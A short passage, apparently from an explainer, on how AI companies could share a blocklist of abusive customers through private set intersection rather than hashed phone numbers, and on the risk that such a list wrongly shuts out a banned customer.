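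Companies can compare records without handing over their customer lists. Replacing each phone number with a hash, a scrambled version that is always the same for a given number, offers little protection, because there are only about ten billion ten-digit numbers and a computer can hash them all and look for matches. Private set intersection is safer. In one version, each company scrambles the numbers on its own list with a secret key, the companies exchange lists, and each scrambles the other's list again with its own key. The order of the keys doesn't affect the result, so a number on both lists ends up with the same value on each, while the other numbers stay hidden.

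A shared blocklist could also shut a wrongly banned customer out of every major model, whereas someone banned by a single company can normally go to a competitor. The companies could limit the damage by treating a match only as a reason to investigate, and by recording which company made the accusation so that the customer knows where to appeal. Each investigation would give an attacker a little more time, though, and at a thousand requests a minute, an hour is enough to collect 60,000 answers.
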